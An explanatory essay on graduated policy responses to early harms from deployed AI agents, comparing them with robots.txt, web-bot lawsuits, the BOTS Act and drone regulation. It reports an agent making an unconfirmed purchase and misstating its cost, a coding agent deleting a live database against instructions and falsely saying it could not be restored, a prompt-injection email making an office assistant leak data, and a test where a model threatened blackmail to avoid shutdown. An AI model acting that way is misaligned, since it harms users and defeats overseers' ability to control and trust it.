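# Graduated policy responses to the first documented harms from deployed AI agents

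## AI agents, early harms and the responses between inaction and a ban

Graduated policy responses are measures of increasing severity that a government matches to the seriousness of an actual or likely harm. For AI agents, they fall between inaction and a ban. A government can ask companies to report what went wrong, require agents to identify themselves, set rules for confining them to a closed environment, or restrict one function while the rest stays on sale. These options became a practical matter in 2025, when agents sold to the public began to cause small, documented harms.

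### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Published definitions vary, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compared them in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, emphasises oversight, describing an agent as pursuing a complex goal over time while people check on it only occasionally.

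Most current agents are a language model inside a loop run by ordinary code, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model the user's request and a view of some tool, such as a web browser or a database. The model produces the next action, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) shows that any of these parts can fail. The scaffolding may leave out an error message, a web page may contain hidden instructions that divert the model (a prompt injection), or the user may have granted more access than the task needs. The paper mentions one agent, with remote access to its user's machine, that changed system settings until the computer no longer worked.

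An agent's mistake is often an action that may be finished before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it. Safety training also seems to carry over imperfectly from chatbots to agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same language model running as a chatbot.

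Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may train the model, another may build it into an agent, a business or private user may put the agent to work, and others may run the websites and tools it uses. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk. The AI Act gives duties to the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. It largely leaves out the makers of outside tools, although much of what an agent can do depends on those tools.

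### Incidents, near misses and deployment

Several later proposals use terms from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

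An incident requires actual rather than potential harm, but the harm can be of any size. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so an unwanted purchase of a few dollars is an incident. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious incident" for events such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, though they note that a run of small incidents can add up to a serious one. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. That decision becomes important once a law sets a reporting threshold, the least serious event that a company must report.

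"Deployed" here means put to use on real tasks or systems, whether by customers or inside the developer's own company. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office, where it sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Both count as deployments, although only the Journal's machine served people outside Anthropic.

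### Two small harms from 2025

Cases are easier to compare when each account covers what happened, what followed, how soon, and with what effect. Two episodes from 2025 are useful to start with because the facts are simple and the losses were small. Both happened roughly a year or more before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, gave it his address and logged it in to grocery services. According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. It then moved on to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Fees and a tip brought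 the bill to $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, but Operator reported a total of $19.68.

OpenAI intended Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing Operator*, also describes training the agent to hand control back to the user when a task requires payment details, but Instacart already had Fowler's card, so there may have been none to enter. By the time the column appeared, OpenAI had acknowledged the failure and promised stricter confirmation requirements. The effect is hard to judge. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that OpenAI's later agent mode in ChatGPT asks permission before buying anything, but Operator was also meant to do that. The statement Fowler quoted gave no figure for how often confirmations failed.

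In the other case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the working system, and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. Its messages to Lemkin then wrongly stated that the database could not be rolled back to its earlier state. He recovered the data by hand.

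Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly offered a refund and promised a postmortem on 20 July, according to NDTV. Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's account, he had announced several changes, chiefly the automatic separation of development and customer databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* later described that feature as being in beta. Replit's remedy looks more reliable than OpenAI's confirmation step, which works only if the agent reliably stops to ask. An agent without access to the customer database cannot delete it, even if it misinterprets or ignores its instructions.

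None of these accounts records any step by a regulator. The OECD's incident monitor did log the deletion, under the title *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and classed it as an incident. Its AI-generated summary describes the data loss as permanent, which Fortune's reporting contradicts. (The event would count as an incident anyway, because it disrupted a business.)

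Even a regulator with clear authority might have done little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it difficult to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures, because even the best governance system can only reduce risk. One case involved a $31 loss, the database in the other was recovered, and both companies had already conceded fault, so a heavy fine would have been hard to defend, which leaves the milder measures.

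### The scale of measures

The table runs from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Measure | Cost to the company | Information for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Staff time, for companies that choose to take part | Whatever companies decide to publish |
| Reporting duties | Record-keeping, investigation, legal review, possible lawsuits | What went wrong, and with enough reports, how often |
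| Identification | Technical changes; lost access where websites turn agents away | Whose agent made a request and who answers for it |
| Containment requirements | Engineering and monitoring; slower work where agents lose network access | Whether the barriers exist and hold under test |
| Capability-specific restrictions | Revenue from one function, user group or place of use | How the system performs without that function or use |
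| Suspension | All revenue from the product while the order lasts | Evidence of a repair, which the company must produce to resume |
| Prohibition | The whole market | Very little, since lawful use ends |

The order is rough, since a strict containment rule could easily be more burdensome than the loss of a minor function. More severe responses also don't produce more information. A ban ends the supply of evidence about how agents behave in use, while a reporting duty leaves the product on sale and can show which function needs restricting. This seems to me the best argument for putting reports early in any sequence, though it holds only if the reports contain something a regulator can use.

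The cost and usefulness of reporting are already in dispute. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary, confidential reporting hub inside the US government, at an estimated $10–25 million a year. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, favoured requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that sweeping reporting duties burden developers, collect information of little use and may invite litigation. Jeanmarie answered that a company with a record of reporting and fixing problems can show a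 court that it acted reasonably.

Thierer's and Jeanmarie's positions are closer than they sound, because Thierer would accept a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is not far from Jeanmarie's mandatory tier. Neither approach would have required OpenAI or Replit to report anything in 2025.

A useful report also needs more detail than a news story can supply. Fowler could reconstruct only some of what Operator had done, and he could not explain why the confirmation step failed. Ezell and colleagues want reports to identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools involved and include activity logs with sensitive details removed. Developers would keep the full logs for investigators. This requires storage and, more seriously, puts privacy at risk, because the logs contain users' prompts and sometimes their personal data. Some business customers have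 agreements that the developer will store nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the standard theory of how mild and severe measures work together. Its enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, where most regulatory activity takes place. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends the licence, and finally revokes the licence for good. The steps can vary by industry. A second pyramid for whole industries runs from self-regulation to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

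Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the company and the regulator both gain from cooperating but each has reason to exploit the other. A regulator does well in this game by cooperating until the company cheats, punishing it when it does, and forgiving it once it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite added that companies have mixed motives. Those that care only about profit are likely to exploit a regulator that only persuades, while constant punishment destroys the goodwill of those that would have complied anyway.

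*Responsive Regulation* argues that a regulator needs many steps short of closure because the threat of closure alone is not credible. Suppose there are five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and the law provides only two punishments, which the public thinks right for C and D. The regulator cannot punish A or B without seeming to overreact, so companies can commit them freely. Even the heavier punishment is too light for E. An agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air has the same problem, because everyone knows it will hardly ever do so.

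The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid also discourage stalling. A company that expects only negotiation can gain from delay, which postpones its costs and may win concessions. If each refusal brings a harsher response, the company does best to settle at the start. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expected a credible severe sanction to keep most cases at the level of persuasion, and they warned that removing it would make self-regulation less likely to work.

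The early evidence was suggestive at best. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* described a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. He conceded that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were. The great power of one agency in the group, the Broadcasting Tribunal, was to revoke licences, a sanction that the theory elsewhere treats as too drastic to be a credible threat. His later summary, *Responsive regulation*, listed newer studies in support, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. Regulators have nonetheless found gradual escalation difficult to carry out.

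The pyramid only partly matches the scale of measures for agents. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator escalates mainly when a company refuses to cooperate, whereas a graduated response to agents can also escalate when the harm is worse. A fully cooperative developer might still face a suspension if its agent were dangerous enough. OpenAI and Replit both belong at the base of the pyramid, since they admitted fault and promised repairs, but the pressure on them came from a newspaper column and a series of social media posts rather than from a regulator. This fits Braithwaite's finding from interviews that executives care about reputation for its own sake. That finding applies less well to harms that never become public.

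Third parties can be given a more deliberate role in escalation. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes a variant called "smart regulation", in which industry bodies and others apply pressure alongside the state. For agents, the obvious candidates for this role are the websites and payment services that an agent needs in order to act.

### Three kinds of trigger

Every measure on the scale needs a trigger, the event or condition that makes it apply. The simplest trigger is actual harm, as in the egg purchase and the Replit deletion. Harm is comparatively easy to prove, but a rule triggered by it applies only after someone has suffered a loss.

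A near miss gives earlier warning than an actual harm. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues cite this case and note that the public advisories omit the details needed to establish how and why the attack worked. Near misses often stay inside companies, so using them to trigger a policy response requires some form of reporting. The usefulness of such a trigger also depends on how well small events predict large ones.

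The remaining trigger is a capability shown in tests, before any event in real use. In one Anthropic experiment, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude was given a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. When Claude found in the emails a plan to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the shutdown. Both this result and the Copilot flaw fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, but they are different sorts of evidence. The Copilot flaw was in a product that people were using, with its safeguards in place, while the Anthropic result came from a situation that researchers had built. Agents sometimes behave differently when they appear to be under observation, so a test can overstate or understate the risk in real use.

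Existing laws often define which systems or companies they cover before any of these triggers applies. The AI Act bases its heavier duties on a system's intended use and on the underlying model's capabilities, with computing power as a proxy for capability. California and New York instead limit their frontier-AI laws to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see the appeal of this approach, because an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives after release, but they warn that it may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

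## Web bots: voluntary rules, lawsuits and narrow statutes

Long before AI agents existed, website owners had to deal with automated programs, known as bots, robots or crawlers, that used their sites. These programs mostly copy pages for search engines and other databases. Their developers first agreed on a voluntary rule. Lawsuits followed once money was at stake, and legislators later passed laws against particular uses, such as buying up concert tickets.

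### Robots.txt

In 1993 and 1994 some robots overloaded web servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed links to scripts that triggered actions, such as recording a vote. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) gives these incidents as the reason for a common rule. Martijn Koster, who wrote the standard, had posted a first proposal in 1993, and by 30 June 1994 a majority of the robot authors on a specialist mailing list had agreed on a revised version. It took roughly a year to agree on this remedy for a fairly minor harm, and no government was involved.

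The remedy is a plain text file, robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site. Each entry names a robot, or uses an asterisk to mean all robots, and lists the addresses it should not visit. Because the pages under /cyberworld/map/ never end, one of Koster's examples closes that section to every robot except one named cybermapper. A robot can learn a site's policy by fetching one file, and the site owner needs no new software.

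Nothing compels a robot to read the file, and the server still sends a closed page to a robot that ignores it and requests the page. Koster acknowledges in the standard that nobody enforces it and that future robots may not use it. But in announcing *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* in July, Koster (1994) wrote that most robots in operation already used it or that their developers had promised to add it soon. Those developers had helped to write the rule, which probably made them more willing to follow it.

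In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued the rule as a proposed standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It settled several details the 1994 text had left open. When two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one that matches more of the address. If the server reports that the file does not exist, the crawler may access any page on the site. If the server is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, at least for a while.

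The file remained voluntary after it was standardised. A "must" in RFC 9309 applies only to operators who want to conform. An IETF draft from June 2022 said crawlers "are expected to obey" the rules, which the final version softened to "are requested to honor". Both versions state that the rules are not access authorization. RFC 9309 advises site owners to control access with a real security measure, such as a login, and warns that listing a private page in the file makes its location public.

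Compliance with robots.txt is hard to measure. A site owner can search the server's logs for a named crawler on closed pages, but a crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser won't show up as a violation. Compliance rates based on crawlers that identify themselves, including those that collect text for AI companies, are therefore probably too high. Compliance also depends on what the operator stands to lose. By 2000 the major search engines appeared to respect robots.txt, according to the federal district court for northern California in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), but the defendant in that case did not.

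### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge was a company of 22 people whose website let shoppers search many auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In April 1999 eBay allowed it to crawl the site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. They failed to agree, mainly because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to send a query only when one of its users made a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually, which made its searches faster and let it alert users to new activity.

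Bidder's Edge stopped including eBay's listings when eBay asked it to, then resumed in November 1999 after learning that rival aggregators were including them. By the end of that month eBay had blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending its requests through other computers, called proxy servers, and eBay sued on 10 December.

The load on eBay was small. Both sides accepted that Bidder's Edge sent about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it transferred, while Bidder's Edge put it at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. eBay claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 in damages over ten months, which it calculated as a proportional share of its running costs. It could not point to any extra expense, and its witness knew of no user who had complained about slowdowns caused by aggregators. Bidder's Edge had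 erased server logs shortly after eBay sued, which it blamed on hardware failures, so eBay could not compare the crawling with its own outages.

eBay relied on trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that covers interference with someone's movable property. It had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally used its computers without authorization and had caused damage by doing so. Authorization was the easier part. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website, but Judge Whyte held that eBay admitted the public on conditions and explicitly told automated visitors that they were not permitted. eBay gave that notice partly through its robot exclusion headers. A rule that nobody enforced had become evidence in court, although eBay's direct demands and the evasion of its blocks probably counted for more.

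eBay's case was weakest on damage. The company compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a competitor's store each day to check prices. Judge Whyte replied that the comparison would be accurate only if the robots made up less than 2% of customers, were invisible and bothered no one. eBay needed to show a threat of irreparable harm, and robots like that might not pose one.

The argument that succeeded was that if the court let Bidder's Edge continue, other aggregators would do the same, and their combined load could slow eBay's system, shut it down or destroy data. Judge Whyte wrote that California law did not require eBay to wait for such a disaster. He had little evidence for the combined load. One expert asked what would happen if 30 or 40 similar companies appeared, and another asked the same about hundreds of users with crawlers. He had better evidence of imitation, since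 Bidder's Edge had admitted that it kept crawling because its rivals were including eBay's listings.

On 24 May 2000, five and a half months after eBay sued, the court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. Bidder's Edge could no longer use automated programs to copy the auction database without written permission, but it could still use information gathered in other ways. eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the order proved wrong. In the terms used for agents, this was a capability-specific restriction, and it came fairly quickly. A drawback of leaving enforcement to the affected companies is that they can use it to serve their own interests. Judge Whyte observed that eBay's motion was partly a tactic to strengthen its position in the licence negotiations.

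### Intel v. Hamidi

A district court then accepted the imitation argument in *Register.com v. Verio*, although the plaintiff could not measure the load on its system. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, another court rejected a trespass claim because the defendant's use was very small and there was no prospect of dozens of others joining in. The Supreme Court of California reviewed all these cases in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

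Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses, criticising the company's employment practices. He removed anyone who asked from his mailing list, but he sent from different computers to evade Intel's attempts to block him. The lower courts ordered him to stop. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that there was no trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. The court did not count employees' distraction, or the staff time Intel had spent on blocking the messages, as harm to the computer system.

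The California Supreme Court left the result in *eBay* intact but rejected, as a statement of California law, a passage suggesting that using even a little of someone's computer capacity is enough for trespass. A plaintiff must show harm to the system, though threatened harm is enough for an injunction. The court read *eBay* as a case of threatened harm and noted that Intel had not shown that others were likely to copy Hamidi. A small load could therefore still justify an injunction, but only if others were likely to do the same and this would impair the system.

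### The BOTS Act

Trespass law protects computers, so it does little for a fan who loses a concert ticket to a bot. Congress addressed that harm in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The Act prohibits getting around a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It also bars people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers events at venues that hold more than 200 people and exempts security research.

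The evasion itself is the violation, so a regulator does not have to prove that any fan paid more. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to The National Law Review.

The FTC announced its first cases under the Act in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed it. FTC (2021) describes three New York brokers who allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets using automated software, hidden internet addresses and hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. The settlements imposed over $31 million in penalties, but the brokers could not afford that and paid $3.7 million. These were the FTC's only cases under the Act before President Trump issued an executive order on ticketing in 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

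In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket reseller. According to The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026), the complaint alleged that the firm bought 2,280 tickets to 38 Taylor Swift concerts despite a limit of six per buyer. The firm denied using bots, and in its own lawsuit it argued that the FTC wanted to shut down the whole resale market (Godoy, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge let the FTC's case proceed, holding that the words "any person" cover people who do by hand what a bot would otherwise do. He did not decide whether Ticketmaster had permitted or encouraged the firm's tactics, and the claim could still fail if it had.

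In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster let brokers evade its ticket limits and collected fees when they resold the tickets. Ticketmaster responded that it enforces its limits and is not liable for what brokers do, but a judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 (Houghton, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, 2026). *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) puts the alleged resale fees at $3.7 billion from 2019 to 2024. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has proposed October 2028. If the allegations are true, they expose a weakness in the Act, because it protects only the controls that a ticket seller chooses to maintain, and Ticketmaster earned money when brokers got past them.

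The case against Elite Events, a Georgia broker, shows how little violators may have to pay. The FTC's July 2026 complaint names the company and its two owners. According to the FTC's announcement of the settlement, Elite employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert. The settlement set a penalty of $10.7 million, of which the defendants will pay $300,000. The owners do not seem to have been much deterred, since they had boasted about their methods in a television documentary in April 2025. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) describes how brokers still buy large volumes of tickets as soon as they go on sale.

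### California's disclosure law

California chose a milder measure for bots that talk to people. *I Am Robot*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, called the law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, the first of its kind in the country. Section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its being artificial. The ban applies only if the user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

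The duty is easy to meet, but the conditions make a violation hard to prove. A business that lets customers assume they are talking to a person may not have the required intent, and a bot that conceals that it is automated but describes the product accurately seems to fall outside the law. Section 17941 also sets no penalty of its own. A bill to amend the law, Assembly Bill No. 410, stalled in committee in August 2025.

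### When the bot acts for a particular person

Robots.txt suits a program that visits many pages on its operator's behalf. A later draft of *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* defined a robot as a program that retrieves a page and then every page it refers to, in turn. An agent that opens one grocery site because its user wants eggs is not obviously a robot in this sense. The file also sorts visitors by program name, so a site owner can disallow an agent but cannot allow it for account holders and disallow it for everyone else.

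Requests made for a user may deserve more lenient treatment. eBay was willing to accept queries that Bidder's Edge sent in response to a user's search. A message in a 1997 email exchange with a co-founder of Bidder's Edge contrasted customers who use a tool to check a site with a single company that does so repeatedly and distributes the results for profit. That contrast is less clear for agents, because a single company may run the agents of millions of customers.

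Permission is harder to settle, because an agent's user often has an account and the right to shop on the site, whereas Bidder's Edge had no permission once eBay withdrew it. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether the user's permission extends to the agent. Cryptographic identification could show a site which agent is requesting access, but it would not determine whether the site must allow it.

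The imitation argument applies well to agents and is in some ways stronger for them. Judge Whyte had to guess how many companies would copy Bidder's Edge, but an agent's developer knows how many users the agent has and how many requests they generate. Trespass still fits the harms of 2025 poorly. When Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, it put no noticeable strain on Instacart's servers, and under *Hamidi* the user's unwanted bill would not count as harm to a computer system.

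The BOTS Act looks like the most useful model because it prohibits a type of conduct, whatever tool a person uses. Someone who told an agent to open ten accounts and exceed a ticket limit would probably be liable under the current Act. The Act also covers sellers who could control the evasion or should have known of it. This test might help divide responsibility between an agent's developer and its user, but it currently applies only to ticket sales.

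The Act could also prohibit harmless conduct. Suppose an agent buys two tickets for one fan, well within the limit, but gets past a test meant to keep automated buyers out of the queue. It may have evaded a control that protects the order of purchase, even though Congress wanted to help fans like this one. (A fan without an agent might still object to losing a place in the queue.) One rule in the Elite Events settlement would raise a similar problem if applied to shopping agents in general. It forbids the two owners to pay for tickets from an account in anyone else's name, which is a sensible restriction on a broker with hundreds of hired buyers. But it would also stop an agent from buying something for a user with the user's own card.

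## Drones: registration and remote identification

Small drones flew in airspace that a regulator already controlled, whereas website owners had to enforce their own rules against bots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to the first minor drone incidents mainly by making drones easier to trace. From December 2015 it required a registration number on each drone, and in 2021 it issued a rule requiring drones to broadcast a radio signal that a nearby phone can pick up. Between those two rules, it set operating limits for commercial flights and required pilots to report serious accidents.

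### The events behind the registration rule

The FAA received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015, according to its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). The document also describes the events that worried the agency most. On 26 January 2015 a man crashed his drone on the grounds of the White House, where flying is prohibited. That September a drone hit an empty section of the stands during a US Open tennis match, and another crashed into a football stadium in Kentucky. In Pasadena, California, debris from a falling drone cut and bruised an 11-month-old girl in a stroller. In October a drone brought down a power line in West Hollywood, affecting 640 customers.

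Drones did more damage near wildfires. In June 2015 they entered closed airspace over a fire near Big Bear City, California, and grounded four firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. Officials put the cost of the failed mission at $10,000 to $15,000, not counting what burned in the meantime. In July a small drone kept aircraft away for 20 minutes from a fire beside Interstate 15 that destroyed 20 vehicles. Officers directing the aircraft estimated that they could otherwise have stopped the fire at under 100 acres.

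The FAA then acted within two months. On 19 October 2015 it announced that the statutory duty to register aircraft covered every drone, including those flown for fun. It published the registration rule on 16 December, and the rule took effect five days later. To move this quickly, the agency skipped the usual draft for public comment, although it had asked the public for information in October. It relied on an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act for cases where delay would be contrary to the public interest, citing the roughly 800,000 new drones it expected people to start flying in the last quarter of the year.

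That forecast was a better argument than the FAA's claim that reports had recently "escalated at an increasing rate". Reports were growing from year to year, but they were not accelerating when the FAA issued the rule. The FAA's own monthly count peaked at 193 in August and fell to 96 in November. The fall was probably seasonal, since reports had also dropped at the end of 2014, and the November figure was still almost three times that of a year earlier.

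### How many sightings were near misses?

In August 2015 the FAA released 764 records of drone sightings under the headline "Pilot Reports of Close Calls with Drones Soar in 2015". The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents about 180,000 people who fly model aircraft, reviewed the records and objected in *AMA Responds to the FAA’s Drone Sighting Report* (2015) that only a fraction were legitimate reports of close calls. Some, including reports of balloons, birds, a UFO and something that "resembled a dog", did not involve drones, it said.

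The Academy repeated the exercise in *An Analysis of the FAA’s March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016). It found that 19 of the 582 records in the second set, or 3.3%, explicitly mentioned a near miss or near collision, compared with 27, or 3.5%, in the first set. Using overlapping data, the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College counted far more. In *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters*, it classified 327 of 921 incidents, or 35.5%, as close encounters by its criteria.

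Much of this tenfold gap comes from how each group treated reports that didn't make clear whether there had been a near miss. The Academy counted a near miss only if the report described one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, some pilots said they had not had a near miss, but most didn't say either way. The Academy's 3.5% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate, and the Academy had an interest in a low number. Bard's researchers had to judge the danger themselves from brief descriptions. The FAA could not settle the matter. A spokesman conceded that the agency could not verify most pilots' reports, because drones rarely show up on radar, and that "close calls" had no regulatory definition.

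Evasive action is probably a firmer measure, because pilots know whether they turned to avoid something. The Academy of Model Aeronautics found 10 such cases in the first set and 14 in the second, though more than a quarter of the records in the second set did not show whether the pilot had taken evasive action. In early 2017 the FAA said it had still not confirmed any collision between a civilian drone and a civilian aircraft, according to General Aviation News' *As drone sales soar majority of reports remain simple sightings* (2017). The FAA still had good reason not to wait for a collision, since one with an airliner could kill many people. But it had counted reports without first defining what it was counting, so it could not say how much of the increase was dangerous.

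### Registration and Taylor v. Huerta

The registration rule covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. An owner aged 13 or over gave a name, a postal address and an email address on a website, paid $5 and marked the drone with the number the FAA issued. Hobbyists needed only one registration for all their drones. The FAA estimated the total cost at $56 million through 2020, much less than its paper system for ordinary aircraft would have cost.

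It is less clear which of the 2015 events a registry would have helped with. Police found the people responsible for the tennis, football and Pasadena crashes without one. Pilots who saw a drone near an airport could not have read a number on its side. A registration number is useful mainly when someone recovers a drone and cannot find its owner. The FAA also argued that registration let it teach new owners the rules before their first flight. That might have prevented some incidents, particularly those caused by ignorance of the rules.

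John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, challenged the rule and represented himself. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 statute, under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The statute defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within the operator's sight, which described most hobby drones. The FAA replied that it had not created a new duty, because much older statutes already required all aircraft to be registered and it had merely stopped overlooking hobbyists. It added that the 2012 Act was meant to improve aviation safety.

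On 19 May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Taylor. Judge Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, wrote that the rule imposed fees, paperwork and penalties, including possible prison time, on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. He concluded that it was therefore a new rule about model aircraft, even if it might improve safety, adding that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". The court struck down the rule only as it applied to model aircraft, and noted that Congress could change the statute.

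Within seven months of the annulment, Congress restored the registration rule in full through a defence act of 12 December 2017, which the law firm Rupprecht Law quotes. In 2018 Congress also narrowed the exemption for hobbyists and made them generally subject to the same registration and identification rules as other drone users. By acting quickly, the FAA had gained about 17 months of registration before the annulment. The gap that followed was avoidable, since the prohibition was already law when the agency wrote the rule.

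### Part 107

For commercial and other non-recreational flights, the FAA had clearer authority but took longer. It proposed rules in February 2015, received more than 4,600 comments and published the final version in June 2016. *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) contains these rules, known as Part 107, which allow routine flights by drones under 55 pounds. A drone must stay within sight of the pilot or an observer, fly no faster than 100 miles an hour, and fly no higher than 400 feet unless it is within 400 feet of a structure. Flights in the controlled airspace around airports need permission from air traffic control. The original rules also prohibited flights at night or over people not taking part in the operation.

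The pilot must pass a knowledge test, but the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. The FAA estimated that qualifying would cost about $150. It reasoned that the limits themselves reduced the two main dangers, a drone hitting another aircraft and a pilot losing control of the drone.

This was a graduated policy that started strict and loosened as the FAA learned more. The agency allowed the lowest-risk flights first and left the rest for later rules. An association of airline pilots' unions objected that the agency was accepting a lower level of safety for the sake of speed. Amazon and several farm groups complained instead that the stepwise approach would delay useful flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight.

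As a compromise, the FAA lets operators apply for a waiver to exceed most of the limits. An operator must describe the flight and give evidence that it would be safe, and riskier flights, such as those over a crowded city rather than open country, require more evidence. The agency refused to exempt whole industries, such as ski resorts. It argued that safety depends on where and how a drone flies rather than on its purpose, and that it did not know whether all ski areas were remote. It also planned to study which limits attracted the most requests and to compare the conditions it attached to waivers with later accident reports.

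Part 107 at first prohibited night flying without a waiver, but since 2021 any certified pilot has been able to fly at night after updated training or testing, using a drone with anti-collision lights visible for three miles. The current text, in the eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), also allows some flights over people. In June 2026 the line-of-sight rule still required the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. Flights beyond their sight need a waiver or an approval outside Part 107, ten years after the FAA described the rule as one step in a broader process.

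### The accident report

Part 107 also requires the pilot to report certain accidents within 10 days. The FAA first proposed requiring a report of any injury or property damage. Commenters asked for a minimum, suggesting property damage thresholds from $100 to $25,000, the threshold for manned aircraft. The agency settled on $500, excluding damage to the drone itself. Damage is measured by the cost of repair or the property's market value, whichever is lower, so a pilot who ruins a $200 object need not report it even if the repair would cost $600.

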